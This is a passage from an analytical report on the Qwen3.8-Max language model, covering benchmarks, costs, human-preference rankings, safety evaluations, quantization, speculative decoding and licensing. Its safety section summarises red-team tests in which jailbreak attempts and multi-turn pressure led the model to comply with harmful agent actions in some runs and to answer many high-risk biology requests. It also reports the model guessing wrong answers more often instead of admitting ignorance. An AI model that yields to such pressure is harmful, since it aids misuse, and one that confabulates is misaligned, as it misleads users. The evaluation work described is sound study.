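According to the card's footnotes, the Qwen team ran its own model on Terminal Bench ten times in Claude Code, with a five-hour limit, and averaged the scores. For other companies' models, it used the best published score for each. Fable 5's score comes from Artificial Analysis, which used a harness called Terminus 2, and GPT-5.6 Sol's comes from OpenAI, which used Codex. The different harnesses could easily account for the two-point gaps between these models.

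On SkillsBench, the team ran all the models itself but used three harnesses: Claude Code for the Claude models, Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenCode for the Qwen models. Other rows combine the team's own runs with figures from public leaderboards. According to a footnote, Fable 5's results "may involve fallbacks", presumably meaning that another model answered some requests.

SWE-bench Pro is a fairer comparison because the team corrected faulty tasks and tested every model on the corrected version, but the scores can't be compared with those published elsewhere. For DeepSWE, the team reported the higher score from two harnesses. That choice can only have raised Max's score, and Max still trails both closed models by more than 13 points, so the weakness is probably real.

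Five of the 31 benchmarks are Alibaba's own. Max beats GPT-5.6 Sol on four of them, but on only nine of the other 23 that have scores for both models. The difference could come from bias in the in-house tests, which outsiders can't rule out, as with RecreationBench. But those tests may simply cover the work that Alibaba cares about most.

### The first independent scores

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. It reportedly withdrew its first score for Qwen3.8-Max, 53, because the API endpoint it had tested was faulty. The Decoder then reported a score of 56, compared with 46 for Qwen3.7-Max and 57 for Kimi K3. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* later reported a score of 58.

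The last increase probably came from a change in the index, not in the model, because Qwen3.7-Max also rose by one point and Kimi K3 by three. With 58 points, Max ranked fifth overall and second among models with public weights, but GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August, scored 60.

Max did best on the agent tests. It scored 51.3% on τ³-Banking, which simulates bank customers making requests, and no other model scored higher. On 6 August it also led a ranking for agent work with 55.4 points, according to 华尔街见闻's *Artificial Analysis榜单*, a Chinese news report. The previous best Chinese model, Kimi K3, had 50.1.

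On GDPval-AA, the test of office work, Max gained 468 points over Qwen3.7-Max and reached 1,739. The test compares models' work in pairs and turns the results into Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a lead of *d* points should win this share of comparisons:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Max's 468-point lead over Qwen3.7-Max means it would win about 94% of comparisons between the two. It would win about 58% of comparisons with Kimi K3, which had 1,685 points. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists two models above Max, Claude Opus 5 with 1,846 points and Claude Fable 5 with 1,743, but the gap to Fable 5 is too small to matter.

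Vals AI, another independent tester, found much more uneven results. Its *Qwen 3.8 Max* reports that the model scored 56.5% on the company's overall index and ranked first of 23 models on its Access to Justice Benchmark, but last of 48 on another test. Vals AI set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to 0.7. Qwen recommends 1.0, so the setting may have affected some scores.

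### Why more steps cost so much

On GDPval-AA, Max took 4.6 times as many turns per task as Qwen3.7-Max (64 compared with 14), but used 15 times as much input because the harness resends the history at every turn.

Suppose the first request contains *p* tokens of instructions and files, and each turn adds *a* tokens to the history. Over *n* turns, the total input is

$$np + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

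The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. The example below uses *p* = 9,000 and *a* = 2,000, chosen to match the reported growth, and calculates both columns at Max's prices.

| | 14 turns | 64 turns | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New text | 35,000 tokens | 135,000 tokens | 3.9-fold |
| Total input | 308,000 tokens | 4,608,000 tokens | 15-fold |
| Input cost without caching | $0.62 | $9.22 | 15-fold |
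| Input cost with perfect caching | $0.14 | $1.39 | 10-fold |

Caching cuts the cost of the long run by 85%, but about four fifths of the remaining cost is still for text the model has already processed. A harness that shortened old tool results could therefore save a lot of money, as long as it didn't remove anything the model still needed or change the history so often that caching stopped helping.

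### Token prices and cost per task

For a million tokens, Alibaba charges $2.00 if they are new input, $0.25 if they are input that it has already cached, and $6.00 if they are output. In China, the prices are ¥12, ¥1.5 and ¥36, according to 量子位's *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-Max来了！冲进全球第一梯队，模型表现直逼Claude* (2026). The article puts the international prices at 40% of Claude Opus 5's for input and 24% for output.

The cost per finished task is less favourable. In the table below, the scores and costs per task come from *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The token prices for Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on model rankings.

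| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $2.00 / $6.00 | 58 | $1.13 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | $2.50 / $7.50 | 47 | $0.54 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 / $15.00 | 60 | $0.86 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | $1.25 / $4.25 | 57 | $0.40 |

The cost per task doubled between the two Qwen models, even though Alibaba cut input and output prices by 20% and halved the price of cached input. At the old prices, Max would have cost at least $1.41 per task. Kimi K3's output price is 2.5 times Max's, but it costs 24% less per task and scores higher. Max still costs much less per task than Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 57 at $2.03.

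Artificial Analysis lists the same token prices for the downloadable model, when Alibaba runs it, as for the hosted model. The medians for large open-weight models are $0.53 for input and $2.10 for output. Artificial Analysis counts four companies that offer the downloadable model through an API, and their prices may differ.

### More guessing on factual questions

Max scored lower than its predecessor on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, but does not penalise a model for saying it doesn't know. The Decoder reports a fall of 10 points. Max answered about 31% of the questions correctly, roughly the same as before, but its hallucination rate rose from 23% to 40%.

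The hallucination rate isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. It covers only the questions that the model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. For every 100 questions, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 31 | 31 |
| Wrong | 16 | 28 |
| No answer | 53 | 41 |

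The new model therefore seems to know about as much as the old one but guesses more often. Nobody outside Alibaba knows why, but reinforcement learning may have rewarded finished work and rarely rewarded the model for admitting it didn't know something. Users who need reliable facts are better off giving the model sources or a search tool.

### What human voters prefer

Arena, the site behind Vision Arena, uses the same kind of blind vote to rank models on text, coding and web development. IT之家 gives the ratings for 3 to 9 August:

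| Ranking | Qwen3.8-Max | Votes for or against it | Leader | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.7-Max preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 6th, 1,497 ± 9 | 4,662 | Claude Fable 5, 1,507 ± 6 | 1,485 ± 7 | 1,475 ± 10 |
| Coding questions | 8th, 1,532 ± 16 | 1,411 | Claude Fable 5, 1,553 ± 9 | 1,542 ± 12 | 1,526 ± 18 |
| Web development | 4th, 1,667 ± 16 | 1,980 | Claude Opus 5, 1,686 ± 11 | 1,675 ± 12 | not in the top ten |

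The leading models score so closely that their exact order means little. In text, Fable 5 leads Max by 10 points, which corresponds to winning 51% of direct comparisons, and their margins of error overlap.

Qwen3.8-Max would win about 53% of text comparisons with the preview version of Qwen3.7-Max, and its lead on coding questions is well within the margin of error. On the office tasks in GDPval-AA, it would win 94%. People who mainly use the model for conversation may therefore notice little difference, while those who use it as an agent should notice a large one.

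In web development, Max clearly leads Fable 5 (1,630) and GPT-5.6 Sol (1,620), and would win about 55% of comparisons with Fable 5. Voters judge a page mainly by how it looks and works in a short trial, so this lead is consistent with Max's lower scores on SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, where the model has to change software without breaking it.

### The September update and the harder index

The September version, Qwen3.8-Max-0902, gained 22 points in web development and took first place with 1,691, according to TechNode. If Claude Opus 5 still had its August rating, Qwen's lead over it was five points, again within the margin of error.

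*阿里更新旗舰模型Qwen3.8-Max* (2026), a news item from 钛媒体, reports that Arena also placed the model among the best for its price, at an average of $5 per million tokens. That average is consistent with a mix of one input token for every three output tokens. Artificial Analysis calculates an average of $1.18 from the same prices, assuming mostly cached input. Agents use an even higher proportion of input. When Artificial Analysis ran its current index on the September version, the model took in 14.6 billion tokens and wrote 151 million, or about 97 input tokens for each output token. Even if every input token had come from the cache, input would have cost about $3,650 and output about $900.

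On this version of the index, 5.0.2, the September model scores 34, compared with a median of 44 for models in a similar price range. It would be a mistake to read this as a fall from 58, because Artificial Analysis has replaced or revised all nine tests:

| Version 4.1.1 (August) | Version 5.0.2 |
| --- | --- |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Terminal Bench 4.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | HLE-Diamond |
| CritPt (physics) | CritPt v2, hard subset |
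| AA-Omniscience | AA-Omniscience v1.1 |
| GDPval-AA v2, τ³-Banking, SciCode, GPQA Diamond, AA-LCR | AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode-AA 2.0, GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench-Science |

The list for the older version of the index comes from Artificial Analysis's page on Qwen3.8-27B. The new index drops GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking, on which Max did particularly well, but keeps a version of AA-Omniscience, on which it did poorly. A different choice of tests would probably have put Max closer to the median.

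The September model is also slow and expensive on the new tasks. It takes 43.3 minutes per task, compared with a median of 11.7 minutes, and costs $10.03 per task. The time covers only writing output, so at the measured speed of 66 tokens per second, the model writes about 170,000 tokens per task, most of them presumably reasoning.

Artificial Analysis now marks the September version as deprecated and recommends Qwen4-Max instead. In November, it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on the index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a related measure, the Progress Index, in early December. Four months after its release, Qwen3.8-Max is therefore well behind the leading open and closed models.

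### Safety evaluations

No government institute seems to have published a safety evaluation of Qwen3.8-Max, although several have tested its rivals and predecessors. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI jointly examined Kimi K3's hacking abilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). CAISI (2026) also assessed GLM-5.2 and found that its safeguards allowed it to help agents develop cyberattacks. In an earlier study, CAISI compared how closely several models, including Qwen3-Next, follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

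The Chinese research institute CAICT tested nine earlier Qwen models and six from other companies in July 2025. It rated most of the 15 as medium risk but did not name the models in most of the published results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

Alibaba's model card for Qwen3.8 has no safety results either. The Qwen team does run safety tests on other models. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), the team's report on a voice model, gives a safety pass rate of 92% for whole conversations, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.

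The most detailed public results come from a competitor, Reflection AI, which tested Qwen3.8-Max alongside its own open-weight model, Beam. It published them in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The tests used 100 human-written conversations for each of 15 kinds of harm, with requests ranging from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. For fraud, a user might ask how to recognise a fake invoice, which is harmless, or ask the model to write one, which is harmful. About half of the conversations included attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

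Reflection ran every conversation three times and had a language model classify the answers. The classifier agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of the cases checked. When a request was harmful, a model passed the test if it refused or helped with something safer instead.

The first column of the table below is a simple average over the 14 kinds of harm for which Reflection reports a Qwen score. The last column comes from a separate test of agents.

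| Model | Harmful requests declined | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Harmful actions as an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam | 89% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84% | 78.1% | 81.2% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 76% | 61.1% | 79.6% | 12.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 74% | 63.0% | 67.0% | 7.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 65.7% | 65.2% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55% | 43.5% | 48.8% | 13.7% |

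Qwen3.8-Max has the highest average of the eight Chinese models tested, but the five other models all have higher averages. It was weakest on biological weapons and did best on fraud, where it declined 83% of requests. The test used only about 70 to 150 different harmful requests for each kind of harm, so gaps of a few points in a single column could be chance.

Reflection used these tests while developing Beam and trained it with a similar scoring rule, which may partly explain Beam's lead. The comparison between Qwen and the other outside models is more trustworthy. The scoring counts any attempt to answer a harmful request as a failure, even if the model leaves out the dangerous details.

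The higher refusal rate doesn't seem to come from excessive caution in everyday use. Qwen3.8-Max refused 2.3% of a sample of 100,000 real chatbot prompts, which is typical of the models tested.

In the agent test, a simulated user began with a legitimate task and then pressed the model over several turns to do something harmful. Qwen3.8-Max complied in 12.8% of the runs. It never complied in a simpler test where it only had to decide whether to take one unsafe step. Pressure over a long conversation therefore seems to weaken its safeguards, which matters for a model built for long tasks. Neither test covered cyberattacks or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

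Reflection also tested Qwen3.8-Max on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The model scored 60%, while half of the human experts scored below 31% on questions matched to their specialities. This is a written test, so it doesn't show that the model could guide someone through the work in a real laboratory.

Qwen3.8-Max did worse on BioTIER, a set of 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse. It and nine other models each refused at most 35.9% of them, while Beam refused 64.6% and two others refused 77.1% and 61.3%. BioTIER includes legitimate research that someone could misuse, which may explain why Qwen3.8-Max refused less often here than in Reflection's own test on biological weapons. Each request was a single message, so a persistent user might get even more help.

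## What does it take to run the published weights?

Even after compression, running the downloadable model at a useful speed takes a server with eight of the largest AI chips. All 2.4 trillion parameters must be quickly accessible because the model may use any of its experts for the next token.

Keeping the experts on a disk would save memory but make the model very slow. In a 4-bit version, the routed experts for a single token take up about 26 GB. A disk that reads 10 GB per second would need 2.6 seconds to load them, or about 43 minutes for a 1,000-token answer, compared with about eight seconds on an eight-chip server. Neighbouring tokens share some experts, which would shorten the loading time a little.

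### Precision and size

Precision is the number of bits the files use for each parameter. Alibaba published the weights at 16-bit and 8-bit precision. Others, including NVIDIA, Red Hat and Inferact (a company that works on the serving software vLLM), have made 4-bit versions.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the usual 4-bit formats store small groups of weights with a shared scale. The values in these formats are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. For example, dividing the weights 0.11, −0.30, 0.04 and 0.22 by a scale of 0.05 gives 2.2, −6, 0.8 and 4.4, which round to 2, −6, 1 and 4. Multiplying the rounded values by the scale gives 0.10, −0.30, 0.05 and 0.20.

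NVIDIA's format, NVFP4, has an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights and so needs about 4.5 bits per weight. If only the routed experts use this format and everything else stays at 16 bits, the files should take up about 1.32 tebibytes (TiB), exactly the size that vLLM lists in its guide:

| Version | Size | NVIDIA B300 chips | NVIDIA H200 chips | AMD MI355X chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | 4.45 TiB | 24 | 48 | 24 |
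| 8-bit | 2.27 TiB | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| 4-bit, AMD's format (MXFP4) | 1.45 TiB | – | 16 | 8 |
| 4-bit, NVIDIA's format (NVFP4) | 1.32 TiB | 8 | 16 | – |
| NVFP4 with some experts removed | 1.04 TiB | 8 | 16 | – |

The guide allows about a fifth more memory than the weights need, for caches and intermediate results. These counts consider only memory capacity, and not every combination is practical. SGLang, another serving program, supports NVFP4 only on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300 but not the older H200. Its only 16-bit setup uses 32 chips, because the model's 64 attention heads don't divide evenly among 24.

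The 8-bit version is slightly too large for one server with eight B300 chips. According to SGLang, the weights take up about 2.4 TB, and the eight chips have 2.30 TB of memory. Developers who want to use only one server therefore need 4-bit weights.

### How much quality does compression cost?

At 4 bits, the measured loss is close to zero. NVIDIA (2026) compared its 4-bit version with the 16-bit original:

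| Benchmark | 16-bit | 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.55 | 92.58 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.43 | 40.55 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 54.44 | 56.21 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 71.50 | 71.63 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 79.93 | 81.73 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command line) | 76.03 | 76.40 |

Rounding the weights shouldn't make a model better, so the gains of up to 1.8 points are probably due to chance. The only loss, 0.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, is smaller than the largest gain.

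In other tests, too, 4-bit versions scored about as well as higher-precision ones. Red Hat AI's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B NVFP4 FP8* lists GPQA Diamond scores of 92.6 for the original and 92.9 to 93.1 for three 4-bit versions. vLLM reports that a 4-bit version scored 92.2% on AIME25, a mathematics contest, while the 8-bit version scored 87.8%, a difference of only four correct answers out of 90. Nobody seems to have compared the versions on tasks that last for days, where slightly more errors per step could add up.

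The evidence is much weaker below 4 bits. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed models, offers a 397 GB version with about 1.2 bits per weight. It runs on a computer with at least 450 GB of memory. This can be ordinary RAM, but the model then runs more slowly than on GPUs. Unsloth's guide has no quality results for this version. When another large model, apparently Kimi K3, was compressed to the same format, it picked the original's most likely next token only 66% of the time.

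Unsloth also warns against using 1-bit versions as agents, because they repeat themselves and fail to call tools. It saw these problems in Qwen3.8-27B, and larger models may have fewer of them. A 1-bit version of the larger Flash-Next scored 68.3% on Terminal Bench 2.1.

Another way to shrink the model is to remove whole experts. vLLM's *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Compression with REAP Expert Pruning* describes a method that runs sample texts through the model and scores each expert *j*:

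$$S_j = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_t g_j(t)\,\lVert f_j(t)\rVert$$

The sum covers the *N*ⱼ tokens that the router sent to the expert, *g* is the router's weight for the expert, and the last factor is the length of the expert's output. An expert that received two tokens, with weights of 0.2 and 0.1 and outputs of length 5 and 6, would score (1.0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8. The method removes the experts with the lowest scores.

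Because the score is an average, an expert that runs rarely but has a large effect can be kept, as long as the sample texts include something that needs it. If they contain no Finnish, for example, the method can't identify which experts matter for Finnish.

Red Hat's pruned version of Max, whose name suggests that a quarter of the experts were removed, has no published quality results. The closest evidence comes from Cerebras' *REAP the Experts*, which reports that shrinking a far smaller Qwen coding model by 20% changed its scores on three customer-service tests by at most 1.4 points. The pruned Max still needs eight B300 chips, so its main benefit is more memory for caches.

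### Splitting the model by slices or by experts

A server can divide the model among its chips in two main ways. In tensor parallelism, every chip holds a slice of every matrix. With eight chips, for instance, each would handle 256 of an expert's 2,048 intermediate numbers. Every chip works on every token and produces a partial result, and the chips then add their results together.

This suits fast replies because all the chips read their shares of the weights at the same time. Generating one token with the 8-bit model requires reading about 95 GB of weights. A single chip with a memory speed of 8 TB per second would take 12 milliseconds, while 16 of them would take 0.7 milliseconds.

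However, the chips have to exchange results twice in each of the 92 layers. Reading the weights takes only about a tenth of the 7.7 milliseconds measured per token on 16 chips. Much of the rest is probably spent on communication and on starting many small calculations. SGLang gained 6–13% just by merging the exchanges with neighbouring steps.

In expert parallelism, each chip holds whole experts. With 16 chips, each holds 32 of a layer's 512 experts, and the server sends each token to the chips that hold its ten selected experts. With a single user, random routing would leave about half the chips idle in a given layer. With hundreds of users, every chip has work, and the server can read an expert's weights once and use them for many tokens.

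The layouts for many users also let different chips, or groups of chips, handle attention for different users. Full attention has only four key-value heads, so splitting it over 16 chips would mean storing each head's part of the KV cache four times.

vLLM gives these speeds for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The figures per user count only output, while those per chip count input and output together.

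| Goal | Version | Main way of splitting | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast replies | 8-bit, 16 chips | slices | 130 tokens/s per user |
| Fast replies | 4-bit, 8 chips | slices | 133 tokens/s per user |
| Many users | 8-bit, 16 chips | whole experts | up to 3,200 tokens/s per chip |
| Many users | 4-bit, 16 chips | whole experts | up to 4,300 tokens/s per chip |

NVIDIA advertises more than 350 tokens per second per user and more than 4,000 per chip for the 8-bit version. A server can't reach both at once, as another vLLM test shows. It used eight chips, the 4-bit version and slices, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request:

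| Simultaneous requests | Tokens/s per user | Total tokens/s per chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 101 | 108 |
| 32 | 41.9 | 1,338 |
| 64 | 26.9 | 1,715 |
| 128 | 18.3 | 2,170 |

With 128 users, the server does 20 times as much work as with one, but each user gets less than a fifth of the speed that a single user would. At Alibaba's API prices for uncached text, the server's tokens would be worth about $150 an hour with 128 users and less than $8 with one. A company that wants to save money by running the model itself therefore needs enough traffic to keep the server busy.

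The memory left after loading the weights often limits the number of users. According to SGLang, space for the Gated DeltaNet memories usually runs out before space for the KV cache. By default, SGLang reserves room for five copies of these memories per request so that it can reuse earlier results. At 16 bits, five copies take as much space as the KV cache of a 15,000-token text.

### Multi-token prediction

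The published files include a small extra module that guesses several tokens ahead. The main model then checks the guesses together, which can take much less time than generating the tokens one by one. The process works as follows:

1. The main model produces a token.
2. The module drafts the next few tokens, each based on the ones before it.
3. The main model processes all the drafts in one pass and calculates its own probabilities at each position.
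4. The software accepts drafts in order until it rejects one. It replaces the rejected draft with a token chosen from the main model's probabilities and discards the rest.
5. If it accepts every draft, the same pass also gives one additional token.

If the text so far is "The capital of France is", the module might draft "Paris", "." and "It". If the main model accepts the first two but replaces "It" with "The", the pass yields three tokens.

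Under the standard rule, the software always accepts a draft if the main model gives it at least as high a probability as the module did. Otherwise, the chance of acceptance is the main model's probability divided by the module's. If the module gave "Paris" 0.8 and the main model gave it 0.6, that chance is 75%. This rule, together with the way the software picks replacements, leaves the probabilities of the final text unchanged, so drafting affects speed but not quality.

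If each draft has the same chance *a* of acceptance and the module drafts *k* tokens, the expected number of tokens per pass is

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k = \frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

The 1 is the token the main model always supplies, *a* is the chance that the first draft is accepted, *a*² is the chance that the first two both are, and so on. vLLM measured an acceptance rate of 64.8% with one draft. At that rate, the formula gives 1.65 tokens per pass with one draft and 2.34 with three.

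The actual gain from one draft was only 3.4% for a single user, and with many users the server became slower. Dividing 1.65 by the change in speed shows how much longer each pass must have taken, if the acceptance rate stayed the same:

| Simultaneous requests | Change in speed with one draft | Implied extra time per pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +3.4% | 59% |
| 128 | −9% | 81% |
| 256 | −23% | 114% |

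A busy server has no spare computing power, so checking drafts takes time away from other users, and the work on rejected drafts is wasted. SGLang therefore turns drafting off in its maximum-throughput setup.

With three drafts, vLLM reports that speed rises by a factor of about 2.3, from 130 to 307 tokens per second in the 8-bit version and from 133 to 304 in the 4-bit one. The 8-bit gain of 2.36 is slightly more than the formula allows at an acceptance rate of 64.8%, even if drafting takes no time. The tests with one and three drafts probably used different texts or settings. At an acceptance rate of 90%, for example, three drafts would yield 3.44 tokens per pass, which would give roughly the reported gain if each pass took 50% longer. The figures are good evidence that three drafts can more than double the speed for one user, but they don't show that three drafts are that much better than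 one under the same conditions.

The formula also assumes that later drafts are as reliable as the first, although each builds on earlier guesses. It leaves out the extra weights that a mixture of experts has to read when it checks several tokens at once. If routing were random, four tokens checked together would use about 39 experts per layer, compared with ten for one token, so the chips would have to read 2.4 times as many weights.

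When draft tokens are rejected, a full-attention layer can delete their keys and values, but a Gated DeltaNet layer has already overwritten its memory. Saving a copy of the memory for every token checked would take about 0.6 GB per token, or 2.3 GB per request with three draft tokens.

SGLang offers an alternative called ReplaySSM, which saves only each token's key, value and gates. After the model checks the drafts, ReplaySSM repeats the updates for the accepted ones, starting from the last saved memory. The result is identical, and the temporary storage shrinks by a factor of about 100.

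### The licence

The downloadable model is free for most users, including businesses, but its licence has special terms for large companies. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, it resembles the MIT licence, a short and permissive software licence, with two additions:

- **Attribution:** products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue have to credit the model.
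- **Separate licence:** companies that sell access to the model or build coding assistants on it need Alibaba's permission if their revenue exceeds $50 million a year.

Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) adds that the $50 million threshold applies to any 12 consecutive months and that the licence has no geographic limits. It describes the threshold as "aggregate revenue", while the other account can be read as counting only revenue from products built on the model. The difference matters for a large cloud company that earns little from this one model.

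Qwen's licence for Flash-Next has a similar structure and defines its terms. Attribution means showing the model's name prominently in the product's user interface. Selling access, or "Model as a Service", means giving others meaningful control over the model's inputs, parameters or training data. It doesn't include forwarding requests to another host. An "AI Work Assistant" is a separate product mainly for coding or office work, so a chatbot inside a shopping app doesn't count.

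If Max's licence uses the same definitions, a bank could run the model for its own staff without asking permission, but the maker of a coding assistant with $60 million in annual revenue would need a separate agreement. Flash-Next's licence is stricter in one respect, because it requires hosts and makers of work assistants to get permission regardless of revenue. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that Qwen3.8-27B comes under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that has neither restriction.

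### What users get from open weights

A company that runs the weights itself can keep its data on its own servers, choose when to change versions, and continue using the model after Alibaba withdraws it. It can also train the model further on its own examples. Training all the parameters would typically take about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 38 TB in total, which would fill more than 140 B300 chips. NVIDIA's software also supports LoRA, which needs less memory because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

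The release doesn't include the training data or the code for repeating the training, so outsiders can modify the model but can't rebuild it.

Most people who want the downloadable model will rent it from a company that has the hardware. In August, NVIDIA listed DeepInfra, DigitalOcean, Fireworks AI, Modal and OpenRouter as places to use it. Modal charges the same token prices as Alibaba. Modal also offers a "Qwen3.8-Max VL", whose name suggests vision, although the public weights don't support it.

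Paying a hosting service to run the open model doesn't always keep data away from Alibaba. Vercel, which passes requests on to model providers, lists the downloadable version under Alibaba Cloud's terms and privacy policies. Users who chose open weights for privacy need to know which company runs the model and how long it stores their data.
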